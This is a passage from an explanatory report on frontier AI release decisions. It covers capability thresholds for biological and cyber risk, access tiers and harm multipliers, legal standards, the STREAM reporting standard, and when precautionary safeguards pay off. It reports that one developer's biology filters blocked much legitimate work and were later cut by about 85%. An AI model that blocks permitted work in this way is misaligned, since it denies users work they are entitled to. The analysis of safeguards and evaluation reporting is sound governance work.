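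The September decision on Opus 5.5 relied heavily on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 across the tests overall, and as still having several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Comparison is an efficient way to assess a similar model, but a series of modest differences can add up, so Anthropic also needs to compare each model with the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for new weapons, so the June and September judgements may not have applied exactly the same standard.

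In November, Anthropic again pointed to weaknesses, this time in Mythos 5.2. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. He describes such decisions as ultimately a matter of "vibes", though he thinks most turn out well. A company has to use judgement when results conflict, but outsiders can check that judgement only if the company explains in advance which results would change its decision.

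A model can meet OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold without any evidence about human users. It can do so by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or by carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra did, and OpenAI (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to do so.

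OpenAI released the model even though it had reached the Critical level. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, tests of the safeguards matter more to the release decision than further capability tests.

**Google DeepMind** defines its threshold by additional harm, so a capability score alone can't show whether a model has reached it. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it estimated harm in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It called the estimates highly uncertain and used them to gauge the rough scale of harm and decide which scenarios to prioritize. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, reports the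 later cyber result in the table. That result is for an older model than those in the other two rows, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for judging which company's models are most dangerous.

Anterola and colleagues show how much these definitions matter. A model could reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, one below Critical, because of what it can do, yet stay below Google DeepMind's threshold because the expected extra harm is not severe enough. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. It dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 but still tests cyber ability and applies cyber safeguards.

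#### Who gets the model

A release decision also covers who can use the model and on what terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

Anterola and colleagues represent such choices with a multiplier on expected harm. Public access through the developer's service counts as 1, restricted access is lower, and downloadable weights can be higher. If public access to a model would add $10 million a year in expected harm, a multiplier of 0.2 for vetted customers would give $2 million, and a multiplier of 3 for open weights would give $30 million. These numbers are invented, and the values in Anterola and colleagues' paper are also only illustrative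 assumptions. A single multiplier can mislead, because vetted customers are fewer than the public but often more skilled. Still, to choose one, the developer has to write down how much protection it expects from restricting access.

#### What the law and the EU code ask for

Some legal standards refer to harm instead of capability. Anterola and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both cover catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model poses such a risk. To argue that it does or doesn't, a developer needs to explain who would use the model, what they would do and how often they would succeed.

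The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act also emphasizes systematic modelling of how a model could cause harm, according to Murray and colleagues. This goes further than a company policy based only on whether a model has passed a capability threshold. The code treats four groups of risk as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes testing for dangerous capabilities as a key component of the code.

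Neither approach yet resembles the rules for aircraft. American regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want AI developers and regulators to be able to set such limits, but the tenfold disagreement over ransomware suggests that this is a long way off.

### What developers' reports leave out

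Outsiders can judge a release decision only if the developer describes its tests properly. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a threat, and which results would raise or remove concern;
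- how the developer built and graded the test;
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and elicitation;
- the results and their uncertainty;
- the human or other baseline;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

When publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by perfectly describing a poor test.

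*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The best result on any one test was 11 of 23 for the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For the virology test, for instance, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the other two companies gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

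Small omissions from a report can hide real changes in a model's abilities. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of its report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this work. SecureBio later tested both models on its harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

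None of the three reports gave an example question, described the elicitation in full, or stated concretely which results would have disproved the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most for a release decision. About eighteen months later, Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic which result would have crossed its threshold. A developer can set a numerical threshold for a single test, as Anthropic did for its virology protocol trial, but it is harder to set one for a collection of tests whose results may conflict.

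All three reports predate STREAM, and newer ones may do better. The assessment also involved judgement by people who had helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to object before finalizing the results. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. STREAM's scoring leaves out uplift trials.

### Acting before there is proof

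A developer that waits for proof of uplift may wait too long. Even a trial as large as Active Site's would usually miss a doubling of the odds of success, and so would a policy of adding safeguards only after a significant result. The cost of waiting also depends on what could go wrong. Safeguards are worth having when:

chance that the model is dangerous × harm the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards

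Suppose a model would add 100 units of expected harm a month if it were dangerous, and safeguards would prevent 70 of those units but place a burden equivalent to 2 units on legitimate users. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 3% (2/70). If the possible harm were only 5 units, the safeguards would prevent 3.5, and the chance would have to exceed about 57% (2/3.5). Neither case requires near certainty, but weak evidence justifies safeguards only when the possible harm is large compared with the burden on legitimate users.

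Righetti separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. Filters for biological and chemical requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a developer starts only after a trial finds a problem, it may have to delay a release or rely on filters that nobody has tried under pressure. Using filters early also gives the developer time to find out which harmless requests they block.

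*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept its restrictions on dual-use work. The size of the cut suggests that the original filters had obstructed a lot of legitimate biology. Anthropic could correct this within the same service, but a developer that releases a model with too little protection can't undo the resulting harm.

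The strongest objection to precaution is that someone can always imagine a harm large enough to justify another restriction. Developers can guard against this problem by naming the threat, reviewing the restriction on a fixed date, and stating which evidence would lead them to relax it. One good reason to relax a restriction would be a trial with experienced users that ruled out more than a small increase in success. The absence of recorded misuse would be a poor reason, because the restriction may be what prevented it.

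Developers can't rely on safeguards when a model's weights are downloadable, because users can remove them. Their main options for precaution are to delay publication, publish a less capable model, or offer the model only as an online service. Delay hinders researchers and businesses that need to run models themselves, but it lets the developer see trial results before publishing weights that it cannot withdraw.
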